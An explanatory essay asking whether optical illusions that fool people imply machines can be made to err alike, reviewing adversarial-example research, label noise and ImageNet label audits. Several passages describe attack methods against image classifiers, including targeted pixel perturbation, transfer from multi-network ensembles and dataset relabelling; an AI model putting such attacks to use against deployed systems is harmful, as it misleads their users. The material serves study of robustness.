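# Does a Recognition Failure That People Can See Mean a Machine Can Be Made to Fail the Same Way?

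## What it means for a machine to fail the way a person fails

The Müller-Lyer illusion is a drawing of two parallel lines of equal length with short fins at their ends. The fins spread outward from one line and fold back over the other. To most people, the line with outward fins looks longer even after they have measured both, so they can tell that their own vision has failed. Image-recognition software also misjudges pictures, sometimes including this one, and researchers in vision science and machine learning compare its errors with people's. One question is whether a failure that people can see in themselves shows that a machine can be made to fail the same way. One reason to think so is that such software mostly learns from answers that people supply.

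Let x be a picture together with a question about it. Then y(x) is the true answer, h(x) is the answer people give and f(x) is the answer the machine gives. Suppose the picture has the line with outward fins on top, and the question is which line is longer: "top", "bottom" or "same". Then y(x) is "same", as a ruler confirms, h(x) is "top", and f(x) may be any of the three.

The question is part of x because the true answer depends on it. Watanabe (2026) found in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* that vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, respond differently when asked which line *is* longer than when asked which line *looks* longer. "Top" is a fair report, not an error, when the question is which line looks longer. The cases below all concern which line is longer.

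| Case | In symbols | Example with the two lines |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | h = f = y | Without fins, people and machine answer "same" |
| Only the person wrong | f = y, h ≠ y | With fins, people answer "top", the machine "same" |
| Only the machine wrong | h = y, f ≠ y | Without fins, people answer "same", the machine "bottom" |
| Both wrong alike | h = f, both ≠ y | With fins, people and machine answer "top" |
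| Both wrong differently | h, f and y all differ | With fins, people answer "top", the machine "bottom" |

A person and a machine make the same error only when both are wrong in the same way. A match on one picture proves little, because a program that outputs "top" for every drawing would pass. Swapping the two lines exposes such a program, because people then answer "bottom" while it still answers "top".

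### Four claims in one question

Asking whether a machine "can be made to fail" the way people do runs together four claims:

- The training claim: someone can train some machine to make the human error.
- The default claim: a machine that learns in the ordinary way from human labels (the categories people assign to inputs) makes the human error without further effort.
- The attack claim: someone can drive an existing machine into the human error by altering its input.
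- The converse: where people recognise something correctly, someone can build a machine that does so too.

The training claim is easy to satisfy for the two lines. Someone can draw thousands of finned pairs, label each with the answer people give, and train a program on those labels. A few lines of code that pick the line with outward fins would work as well.

The default claim, that ordinary training produces the human error, does not follow from the claim that training can produce it. Suppose a network learns from human labels on bare pairs of lines, where people are nearly always right, and ends up comparing lengths by counting dark pixels along each shaft. When fins are first added to two equal lines, it still outputs "same", because the fins lie off the shaft. It has learned from people without picking up their error. Only the reverse holds, trivially, because if ordinary training produces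 the error, training can produce it.

The pixel counter may still satisfy the attack claim. An attacker could add specks just past the ends of the top line, too faint for people to notice but dark enough for the network to count. The output would change to "top", which is the human error, although fins play no part in producing it. Whether the default claim implies the attack claim depends on how much the attacker may change. With no limit, it does, because drawing fins on a bare pair is itself an alteration. With a limit of a few grey levels per pixel, full black fins might fool a machine even though no permitted change would alter its output on any bare pair.

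As for the converse, people correctly judge bare lines to be equal. The pixel counter does too, although it never makes the human error on finned lines. The program that always outputs "top" makes that error but gets bare lines wrong, so sharing a human error does not bring a machine closer to sharing a human success. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual reasoning behind the converse, which is that before anyone had working object-recognition algorithms, human vision served as an existence proof that someone could build them.

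The training claim and the converse both assert that some machine exists, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. Training one network successfully shows that a network can learn the task. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) point out in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that a failure shows only that a particular network did not learn the task with the data and training procedure used. The default and attack claims concern machines that people have already built or would ordinarily build, so experiments can count against them more directly.

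### How a classifier learns, and how someone makes it fail

An image classifier takes a picture as a grid of numbers and assigns a probability to each category on a fixed list. The category with the highest probability is its answer. Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. AlexNet, the network that began the current era of computer vision in 2012, has about 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

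For each photograph, the training program checks how much probability the network gave to the human label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. The target function is the mapping the network should end up matching. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the source of the answers an "oracle" and notes that for images the oracle is often a group of human annotators. In the notation above, when people supply the labels, training moves f towards h, and towards y only to the extent that people are right.

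An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately built to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The standard recipe turns training around, holding the weights still and adjusting the pixels. Starting from a picture x, the attacker looks for a picture x′ that minimises

−log P(t | x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here t is the wrong category the attacker wants, and P(t | x′) is the probability the network gives it. ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε, the perturbation size, is the limit on that change. With ε = 0.01, so that no pixel changes by more than one percent of its range, Wichmann and Geirhos got a standard network to classify a photograph of bananas as a baseball, a power drill or an African crocodile.

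In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) explains that ε is meant to keep an altered picture's label correct, not to measure whether people can see the change. Having people label each altered picture is slow and expensive, so researchers reuse the original's label, and ε should be as large as possible while that label stays correct. This is also a reason to measure the largest pixel change. In ordinary Euclidean distance, a handwritten 4 and a 9 can be only 2.83 apart, while random noise that leaves a 4 recognisable as a 4 moves it by 4.8. Measured by largest pixel change, the noise is 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so the noise is correctly ranked as the smaller change. No such measure matches human judgement in every case, though. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a slight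 rotation, which people hardly notice, produces a large distance, while removing a few important edges can produce a small one.

This method requires access to the network's weights. When attackers can't access a system's inner workings, such as a person's, they rely on transfer, which means that an adversarial example made against one system often affects another. Transfer is more likely when the picture is built to fool several networks at once. In an experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, pictures built against four networks reduced a fifth network's accuracy to 6 percent or less.

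The main defence is adversarial training. Developers generate altered images, keep the original human label on each, and train the network on those as well, so that its answer stays stable when pixel values change slightly. A network that resists small perturbations, usually because of this training, is called robust. According to Wichmann and Geirhos, however, adversarial training only increases the perturbation an attacker needs, and the resulting models do particularly poorly on rotated or low-contrast images.

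### What counts as a mistake

An attack succeeds when the machine makes a mistake, but researchers disagree about what counts as a mistake. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) group the definitions by what they compare with f(x′), the machine's output for the altered picture: its output for the original picture, f(x); the true answer for the original picture, y(x); or the true answer for the altered picture, y(x′). These definitions all agree if the machine was right about the original picture and the alteration doesn't change the true answer.

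Otherwise the comparisons give different results. Suppose someone lengthens the top line of a bare, equal pair by 2 percent, and the machine's output changes from "same" to "top". That is a mistake compared with f(x) or y(x). But the top line is now longer, so the machine is right compared with y(x′), and a machine that still answered "same" would be wrong. Diochnos and colleagues recommend the comparison with y(x′). *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) states the practical objection that researchers usually have no labels for altered pictures. A ruler can supply the label for altered lines, but there is no equally simple way to label an altered photograph of a cat.

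Some authors define the correct answer by human judgement. *MagNet* (2017), a paper on defending classifiers, defines ground truth as people's prevailing judgement, and the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) interprets it as how a human would classify the data. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a paper on medical scans, states a condition common in the field, h(x′) = h(x), which means that the alteration must not change the human response.

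These conventions are workable for someone building a defence, but they settle the question of shared failure in advance. If the correct label y is defined as the human response h, people are never wrong. Every row of the table in which they err is then empty, and there is no human error that an attack could make a machine repeat. And if the human response must survive the alteration, a picture that changes people's answers cannot count as an adversarial example.

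Elsayed and colleagues reject both conventions. They argue that an adversarial example is defined by causing a wrong answer, not by causing an answer that differs from human judgement. For example, people in a hurry are bad at guessing whether a number is prime, but we want the correct answer from a machine. Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that human labellers may be the best available approximation to the truth in object recognition, but that people fall for optical illusions, and a machine could ideally be harder to fool. On this view, there can be adversarial examples for people too. The Müller-Lyer drawing comes close to being one, because its design reliably leads people to a wrong answer that a ruler can disprove.

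We can't check the label of a photograph by measuring it. Once someone has altered its pixels, a photograph of a cat no longer records a real scene, and Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that its true category is hard to define. They therefore count an answer as wrong when it differs from h(x), the label people gave the *unaltered* photograph. The response under test is h(x′), the label other people give the altered picture after seeing it for less than a tenth of a second. People can be wrong by this standard because the two human responses can differ.

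This works only if the alteration leaves the true category unchanged. To check that, Elsayed and colleagues rely on viewers with unlimited time, who generally still recognise the original animal. If a more thorough alteration made people report a dog however long they looked, the picture might have fooled them or it might have become a picture of a dog, and looking again could not settle which. Elsayed and colleagues concede that work on viewers with unlimited time will need a better way to establish the true category than labels people assign by eye.

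Carried-over labels also cause trouble when the network keeps the original answer and people don't. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, altered small photographs until they looked like coloured noise, while a network kept giving the original label with almost complete confidence. Scored against the carried-over labels, the network is 100 percent accurate, and a pilot with five participants suggested that people do far worse. That would put these pictures in the row where only the person is wrong, though it seems very doubtful that "dog" is the right answer for an image of noise.

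Wichmann and Geirhos also score altered pictures by the original label, but they object to extending the term "adversarial example" to illusions and to hard or ambiguous photographs. In their view, adversarial examples are a problem for networks because an attacker can start from any picture, choose any wrong category and get there with a tiny change. Illusions, they argue, are very particular drawings, and some photographs are just hard or ambiguous. Their "crocodile conjecture" holds that no change of at most one percent per pixel will make people classify the bananas as a crocodile, given a direct view of at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now?*, prefer Goodfellow's broad definition, which doesn't require the change to be small.

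Much of this disagreement is about what counts as an adversarial example. People plainly have them under the broad definition, but Wichmann and Geirhos knew of none in 2023 under the narrow one. Neither result shows whether people and machines share a given error. Determining that requires a way to establish the correct answer without relying on people's response to the altered picture. This could be a ruler measurement, or a label from before the alteration combined with a believable limit on ε.

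### Comparable tasks and constraints

Even when the true answer is agreed, f(x) and h(x) may differ because of the test. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, borrows from cognitive science the distinction between competence, what a system knows, and performance, what it does when prompted. Infants drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support. They know about gravity, but their poor motor control hides it. Firestone asks that people and machines likewise be compared on similar tasks under similar constraints.

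Comparing how a person and a machine judge the two lines can easily go wrong. A person sees the screen sharply only at the centre of their vision, while the machine receives exact pixel values. A classifier that can answer only "top" or "bottom" must get equal lines wrong, whatever it computes internally. A classifier of everyday objects has no output for length. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox of psychological tests for neural networks, works around this by training decoders to estimate line length on drawings with the fins scattered over the canvas, then presenting drawings with the fins in place.

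Firestone's remedies are to put human limits on the machine, put the machine's limits on people, or, where neither makes sense, adapt the task to each. Limiting people can change the comparison considerably. Some networks classify certain patterns of bars and swirls as a crossword puzzle, which nobody would say unprompted. But the network must choose from its list of labels, and people who must also choose from a short list agree with it more often than chance would predict.

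Asking people to name what they perceive can also understate what they take in. Lepori and Firestone tested people on garbled voice commands that a speech recogniser accepts but that listeners in earlier research could not transcribe. Their listeners could still tell the clips from the same clips played backwards, and could supply the last word of a familiar phrase. Judged by transcription alone, these clips would have counted as "only the person wrong".

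Matching conditions does not always bring human and machine performance closer. Kul and Wills (2026), in *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, imposed similar constraints on both and found that recent models match or exceed people under conditions that suit machines, but struggle with certain real-world categories unless they get further training or a task-specific set-up. Firestone cites a starker case from 2018, in which nine networks stayed at or near chance when judging whether two simple shapes were the same. People learned one of these problems from six examples, while the best network for it was still not significantly above chance after a million. Differences in eyesight, label lists or tasks do not explain that gap, and Firestone takes it as a real difference in competence, though only for networks of that design.

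## The argument from human labels, and where it stops

Even when people and machines face the same task on equal terms, there is a simple reason to expect some of their mistakes to match, which is that people supply the answers most image classifiers learn from. In steps, the argument is:

1. People label a set of inputs.
2. Their labels define a target function.
3. Training adjusts the machine until its answers match the target function.
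4. If people reliably give the same wrong answer to some kind of input, that wrong answer is part of the target function.
5. So the trained machine gives the wrong answer too.

The argument supports the training claim, which needs only one such machine, like the program trained on people's answers to thousands of finned pairs.

The default claim also requires that the ordinary training set contain inputs that trigger the error, and that people labelled those inputs by eye. Neither holds for the Müller-Lyer illusion and a typical photo classifier. The photographs used to train AlexNet were labelled with the names of objects, and nobody asked the labellers to compare the lengths of lines. If such a network is sensitive to the fins at the ends of the lines, it didn't copy that sensitivity from the labels.

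### What seeing the error changes

People who know they misjudge the lines can still label the drawings correctly, by measuring both lines and entering "same" for every drawing with fins. If the same network is trained on these labels, with the drawings and procedure unchanged, it moves towards the true answer instead of the human one. The program that draws the lines can also supply the labels without anyone judging them, because it already has the lengths.

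A developer can label a sharp portrait with the person's name, then blur the picture and keep the label. A network trained on many such pairs may learn to name faces that people can't, provided the blur has left enough information to tell the faces apart. If it hasn't, no choice of labels will help, because any observer who has only the blurred picture will do badly. The human failure then carries over to machines, though a machine may guess a different wrong name.

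Once people can see an error, the developer can therefore choose between two sets of labels, the human labels h(x) and the correct labels y(x). A developer modelling human vision would use h(x), while one building a measuring device would use y(x). People have to notice an error before they can correct it, but noticing it doesn't determine whether the developer will train the machine to imitate it or avoid it.

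### Random and systematic label errors

Step 4 includes the word "reliably" because labellers also make mistakes that don't repeat. Suppose five people label each drawing "same" or "different", and the majority decides. The lines are equal, so "different" is wrong.

Take bare lines first, and suppose the labellers are in a hurry, so that each one presses the wrong key 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong when at least three of the five do:

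10(0.2)³(0.8)² + 5(0.2)⁴(0.8) + (0.2)⁵ = 0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.0003 ≈ 0.058.

Suppose that when fins are added, 80 percent of people give the answer the illusion suggests and the rest answer correctly. If five people picked at random label each drawing, the same sum with 0.2 and 0.8 exchanged gives a probability of about 0.942 that the majority label is wrong. With more labellers, that probability rises toward 1, while without fins it falls toward 0.

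| Labellers per drawing | Vote wrong if each errs independently 20% of the time | Vote wrong if 80% share the illusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Much the same happens without a vote. If a network is trained on one label per drawing, with nothing to distinguish the mislabelled drawings, it does best by matching the proportions, giving "same" a probability of 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. It then answers with the more probable option, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. The network therefore learns systematic errors in the labels, while random ones mostly cancel out.

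Random labelling errors mostly cancel, but not completely, because a large network can memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, demonstrates the effect with a toy problem. The images are all black or all white with faint pixel noise, and 10 percent of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a standard network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9 percent of the training labels, and a change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data produced a robust network. Fitting the random errors made the network very easy to attack without teaching it any human mistake.

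### Labels leave most inputs open

Steps 2 and 3 have a bigger gap. People recognise a tortoise using a rule they can apply but not write down, and developers try to convey that rule to the machine through labelled examples. The labels specify the answers only for the pictures in those examples. If a question has two possible answers and just 20 pictures are unlabelled, there are 2²⁰ (more than a million) ways to answer it for those pictures, all consistent with every label. The network's design, the training procedure and the regularities in the training pictures determine which of these the network learns.

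Testing on new photographs catches disagreements between the network and people on typical pictures, but an attacker looks for atypical ones. These can be so rare that no random test would find one, yet still be easy to find by following the network's gradients.

One might hope that a network which agrees with people on thousands of new photographs has learned to look at roughly what people look at. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave strong evidence against this. They define a feature as any number that can be computed from a picture, such as a score for how furry it looks. Take two categories, coded as a label ℓ of +1 or −1. A feature g is useful if it correlates with the label, so that on average

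E[ℓ · g(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that the rules permit:

E[min over δ of ℓ · g(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful but non-robust feature helps a classifier label ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it mislead the classifier with a small change to the picture. Standard training rewards any feature that predicts the label, robust or not, so a faint pattern counts as much as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts equally well.

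To show that such patterns exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a chosen wrong label, then made that its label in the dataset. To a person, the resulting dataset looks entirely mislabelled, with a photograph of a dog marked "frog", for example. They trained a new network only on this dataset and tested it on ordinary photographs with the usual labels. When they chose the wrong labels at random, the new network got 63.3 percent right, compared with 95.3 percent for a network trained normally and 10 percent for guessing.

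They also ran a version in which every picture in a category got the same wrong label, so that all the dogs, for example, were labeled "frog". A network that learned from the visible content of these pictures should call the dogs in the test "frog" too, and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7 percent. Only the alteration to the training pictures, which people hardly notice, could have taught it the right answers.

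This weakens the inference from "trained on human labels" to "errs like a human". Real networks, like the imagined pixel counter, can match people's labels on new pictures while relying on evidence that people don't use. So a drawing that misleads people gives us no particular reason to expect the networks to make the same error.

Later work has extended the result. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same distinction to medical images, where the non-robust features look like noise when isolated. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead standard models even in unaltered pictures, and identifies unaltered test photographs on which robust models do better. It also describes a dissenting view from 2023 that non-robust features are shortcuts, useful for learning from labels but not for other kinds of learning. If that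 is right, labels are partly why networks depart from human vision.

It is less clear how much of the problem these features explain. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, treats it as unavoidable that the features behind adversarial examples are more than overfitting to quirks of a training set, and suggests that people may miss them because they lack the acuity or cannot grasp patterns spread across a whole image. But Nakkiran, in a published reply to Ilyas and colleagues, had already constructed adversarial examples that do look like quirks. The method pushes one network towards the wrong label and ten others, trained on the same task, towards the right one. The resulting pictures fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for a standard attack.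 A network trained on these pictures with the shifted labels also learned nothing useful, getting 2.5 percent of ordinary photographs right, while one trained on standard adversarial examples got 23.7 percent right.

Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they had noted this in a footnote to their paper. They added that the pictures that failed to fool other networks were also the ones from which networks learned nothing useful, as their theory would predict. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026), Crawford, Khanna and colleagues reproduced both results and estimated how common each kind of example is by checking whether an attack on one network also shifted the outputs of four others trained in the same way. When no pixel could change by more than 3/255 of its range, about 40 percent of the successful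 attacks barely affected the other networks. At 8/255, a common limit in this research, that share fell to 0.2 percent. So quirks of a single network account for many of the smallest attacks and useful features for nearly all of the larger ones, but neither kind depends on anything that people misperceive.

Checking the labels doesn't help either, because people could agree with every label in a dataset that trains a network to make mistakes. Nakkiran notes that the relabelling experiment also works in reverse. Someone who imperceptibly alters every training photograph but leaves the labels correct can make the trained network give a shifted answer 43.7 percent of the time, classifying cats as birds and dogs as deer.

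### Whether more training closes the gap

Two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed in 2018 about whether this gap is permanent. The 2024 essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes their exchange. Yudkowsky was concerned about a machine that has to reproduce human-like cognition within a boundary that human-labelled data only implies. He expected training by gradient descent (gradual weight adjustment) to produce "weird squiggles" in the learned function. These are inputs that look typical of the training data but were not in it, and on which the machine departs from what the labellers intended. He thought no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them all.

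Christiano thought networks most likely fail on adversarial perturbations because they lack capacity and data. The smallest network that classifies every slightly altered photograph correctly is bigger than the smallest network that gets most photographs right, so ordinary networks are too small for the harder task. He expected adversarial training to produce a network that resists these perturbations if it had enough capacity and data, and he asked whether Yudkowsky wanted to predict the opposite.

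They agreed that such inputs remain after ordinary training on human labels, which is the point that matters most for the label argument. They disagreed about whether a better-resourced procedure would eliminate these inputs. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* tentatively sides with Christiano, partly because attacks on robust models sometimes change people's judgements too, which suggests that those models have come closer to human categories.

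Crawford and colleagues measured how much adversarial training helps a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10. At 8/255, an ordinary network's accuracy falls from 94.1 percent to 0.7 percent, while the adversarially trained network is still 61.6 percent accurate. However, the training lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs to 87.8 percent, and at 16/255 the trained network is only 14.2 percent accurate. Adversarial training is a large improvement but is far from solving the problem. These results don't refute Christiano, whose prediction was about networks with enough capacity and data.

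Changing the training pictures helps less than changing the training procedure. Ilyas and colleagues built a dataset meant to contain only the features a robust network uses. They started from unrelated photographs and adjusted each one until the robust network's internal values matched those for a labelled training picture. Ordinary training on these pictures produced some robustness. In the reproduction by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy under attack at 3/255 rose from 3.7 to 42.2 percent, but at 8/255 it was only 2.0 percent. Their explanation is that the new network found non-robust features in the supposedly robust pictures.

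Adversarial training also gives each altered picture the original's label, which may no longer fit. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that having people label the altered pictures directly may not be safe either, because people may have adversarial examples too. More training on human labels can bring the machine's answers closer to people's answers, including the wrong ones.

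### Why forcing a wrong answer is cheap

None of this protects an ordinary classifier from attack. The attack claim is easy to satisfy because the attacker chooses the target label t. In Nakkiran's tests, the standard method produced the chosen wrong label 99.6 percent of the time while changing each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range, about 3 percent.

*Explaining and Harnessing* (2014) offered an early explanation: small changes to an image can fool networks because networks behave almost linearly. Designers favour components that behave linearly because they make training easier. In a linear classifier, the score for a category is a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative, raises the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. No single change is noticeable, but 150,000 of them together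 can raise the score by a large amount.

Suppose that people often mistake a blurred photograph of a husky for a wolf, and an attacker gets a network to output "wolf" for a sharp photograph of the same husky. The network now gives the same wrong label as people, but this isn't evidence that it perceives the husky as they do. The attacker chose "wolf" as the target t, and could have used the same method to get "teapot" from the same photograph.

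A more informative test would compare how large a change each wrong label requires, to see whether "wolf" takes a much smaller change than "teapot". Even if it does, the network might put huskies near wolves because the animals really are alike, without being sensitive to blur in the way people are. It would be better evidence if the network, without any attack, output "wolf" for the blurred photograph and "husky" for the sharp one. A successful attack is somewhat stronger evidence when the model is robust, because the attacker can no longer get any label they choose with a tiny change.

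### Human success as an existence proof

The converse argument starts from what people get right. The claim that human vision served as an existence proof for object recognition has held up well, since machines now recognise objects. Elsayed and colleagues apply the same reasoning to adversarial examples. They argue that if we knew conclusively that the brain resists some class of them, that would prove that a similar mechanism is possible in machine learning. If we knew that the brain can be fooled, security researchers should perhaps stop trying to make models robust and instead design systems that stay secure even when some parts are fallible.

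Proving that some system can do a task doesn't show that training on labels will produce such a system. Brains differ from the classifiers in question in ways that might matter. Elsayed and colleagues note that the visual cortex has many times more feedback connections than feedforward ones, that the eye's resolution falls off away from the centre of vision, and that people explore a scene by moving their eyes instead of taking it in as one static image. Human success may depend on some of these differences, and a label records only the final answer.

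Training can miss a solution even when it is simple to state. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues with two classes of points, which lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. A perfect classifier only has to measure the distance from the centre. A network trained on a million correctly labelled points made no errors on 10 million random test points, but it would still misclassify some points on the spheres because its boundary was an ellipsoid with most of its axes the wrong length. Some axes ended inside the inner sphere, and others extended beyond the outer one.

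A more general obstacle to the converse comes from Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They argue that a classifier which sometimes errs on randomly noisy pictures should also be expected to have errors very close by. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of a picture that the classifier gets right, and let μ be the proportion of noisy copies it gets wrong. Assume for now that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and that it lies at distance d from the original. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary then matters. However many pixels there are, that part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, and the classifier errs when it exceeds d. The probability of this is Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal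 variable falls below z. Setting it equal to μ and solving for d gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. If these are scaled from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the nearest error is about 0.23 away, because Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. The noise typically has length σ√n = 0.1 × √150,528, or about 38.8. So a classifier that gets 99 percent of the noisy copies right has an error roughly 170 times closer to the original picture than those copies are. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over all the pixel values, alters each by less than a fifth of one grey level. Ford and colleagues give the same calculation for CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values. The nearest error is again 0.23 away, but the noise has length only 5.54, because its length grows with the number of pixels and the distance to the error doesn't.

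Real networks don't have flat boundaries, but the ones Ford and colleagues measured came close to the formula. At σ = 0.08, 0.1 percent of noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at distance 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024.

Without the assumption of flatness, the mathematics guarantees less. The general theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, holds for a boundary of any shape, but it only bounds distances from the noisy copies. If the error rate μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The original picture could still be far from any error. For example, a classifier could err only on pictures more than about 39 away from the original, a region that contains just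 the outermost 1 percent of the noisy copies. Most noisy copies would then be within a few tenths of the nearest error, as the theorem requires, while the original would be about 39 away.

For the converse, it is safer to hope that a machine can do what people do than that it can be free of nearby errors. Under the flat-boundary formula, a machine whose nearest error is at a distance of even 1 would err on only about one in 10²³ noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Training on noisy pictures does not come close to that error rate. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise at σ = 0.15, and it got 99.9 percent of the noisy training pictures right but only 77.5 percent of the noisy test pictures. People did better than the networks of the time on noisy pictures, so there was still room for improvement. But if people also err on some noisy pictures, and we treat a person as a fixed function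 from pixels to answers, the theorem applies to them too.

It doesn't follow that people and machines share those errors, because the formula gives the distance to the nearest error but not its direction. Suppose that a person and a machine have flat, parallel boundaries on opposite sides of the same picture, each 0.23 away. Each has errors very close to the picture and errs on 1 percent of the noisy copies, but they never err on the same copy. If the two boundaries are instead at right angles, they err together on one copy in 10,000, the rate expected by chance. Even when both err on the same copy, they may give different wrong answers if there are more than two categories.

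The assumptions behind the flat-boundary case are also much less plausible for people. People's answers to the same picture can vary from one viewing to the next, and a change of a fifth of a grey level per pixel seems very unlikely to reliably alter what anyone sees in a clear photograph. People may make fewer errors at that noise level, or their boundary may curve away from clear pictures, as in the example with the large margin.

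## How good a standard human labels are

Researchers usually count a machine's answer as wrong when it differs from the human label, so mistakes in the labels distort any comparison between human and machine errors. The most closely checked labels are those of ImageNet, the collection of photographs in 1,000 categories used to train AlexNet. Developers still test most new classifiers on its 50,000 validation photographs, which they keep out of training.

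An ImageNet label can differ from what a person would say on seeing the photograph. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that the label typically comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph, and often doesn't name the most prominent object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that in nearly a third of photographs with several objects, people choose a main object other than the labeled one.

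### What audits of the labels have found

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that, on average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels in ten popular test sets were wrong. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and people checked them. In 2020, Shankar and colleagues relabelled 20,000 of ImageNet's validation photographs. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that roughly 20 percent of these had more than one valid label, so a classifier could name something plainly visible and still be marked wrong.

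Volkov and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 photographs. They trained seven annotators, who drew boxes around the objects from ImageNet categories that a viewer would notice straight away. By this standard, about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong. That figure includes the labels of the 3.8 percent of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. A third of the photographs show objects from more than one category.

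The number of errors an audit finds depends on how it checks the labels. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) asked five raters per task which of several names proposed by models applied to a photograph. When every model agreed with the original label, the audit kept it without asking anyone, so it could miss errors that every model repeated. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared these labels with newer ones. The original label is wrong for 15.7 percent of photographs according to the 2020 audit and 11.1 percent according to the 2026 one. The two audits disagree about whether the label is right for 14 percent of photographs, which is more than the newer audit finds wrong. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, only 0.8 percent of test labels differ from the most common answer among about 50 people.

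### Machine errors that are really label errors

Someone looking for failures that people and machines share might start with photographs that every machine gets wrong. Guo ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's validation set and found 1,892 photographs that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the 2026 audit, 61 percent had a wrong label, and another 26 percent had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11 percent were the hard pictures such a search is meant to find, correctly labelled photographs of a single object that none of the classifiers could name.

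In these cases the person who supplied the label made the mistake and the machine may have been right. But networks trained on ImageNet also seem to repeat some of the errors in its labels. The accuracies that Volkov and colleagues report for EVA-02, the best of the ten models they compared, are enough to put a lower bound on how often:

1. EVA-02 gave the original label for 91.33 percent of the 48,114 photographs that show an ImageNet object, or about 43,940.
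2. On the photographs whose original label is right, it gave an acceptable answer about 42,570 times, so it can't have matched the original label more often than that.
3. At least 1,370 of its matches must therefore be on the 4,150 photographs whose original label is wrong.

So EVA-02 gave the same wrong answer as the label on at least a third of the mislabelled photographs. A category picked at random would match the wrong label about one time in a thousand. EVA-02 named an object that was in the photograph about as often as it repeated the wrong label, on roughly 1,400 of the photographs. These photographs were not part of the training set, so memorised labels are unlikely to explain much of the agreement with the wrong labels.

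This gives the default claim some support, since nobody set out to teach EVA-02 these mistakes. However, some categories look alike, and a network could confuse two similar snakes even if every label it learned from was correct. A comparison with GPT-5.4, a vision-language model that relies less on ImageNet's labels, suggests that the labels are part of the cause. On photographs of a single object whose original label is right, EVA-02 was 97 percent accurate and GPT-5.4 was 81 percent accurate. On single-object photographs whose original label is wrong, EVA-02's accuracy fell to 36 percent and GPT-5.4's to 46 percent. However, the annotators could see suggestions from other models, and Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that this may have influenced them.

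### What happens to the rankings

Correcting the labels changes the order of the models only slightly. Northcutt and colleagues found that the relative rankings stayed the same. In the newer comparison by Volkov and colleagues, the top two models kept their places, while EfficientNetV2, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, fell from third to fifth. Vision-language models such as GPT-5.4 gained five to six percentage points and EVA-02 gained only 0.05, but the vision-language models had started too far behind to overtake EVA-02.

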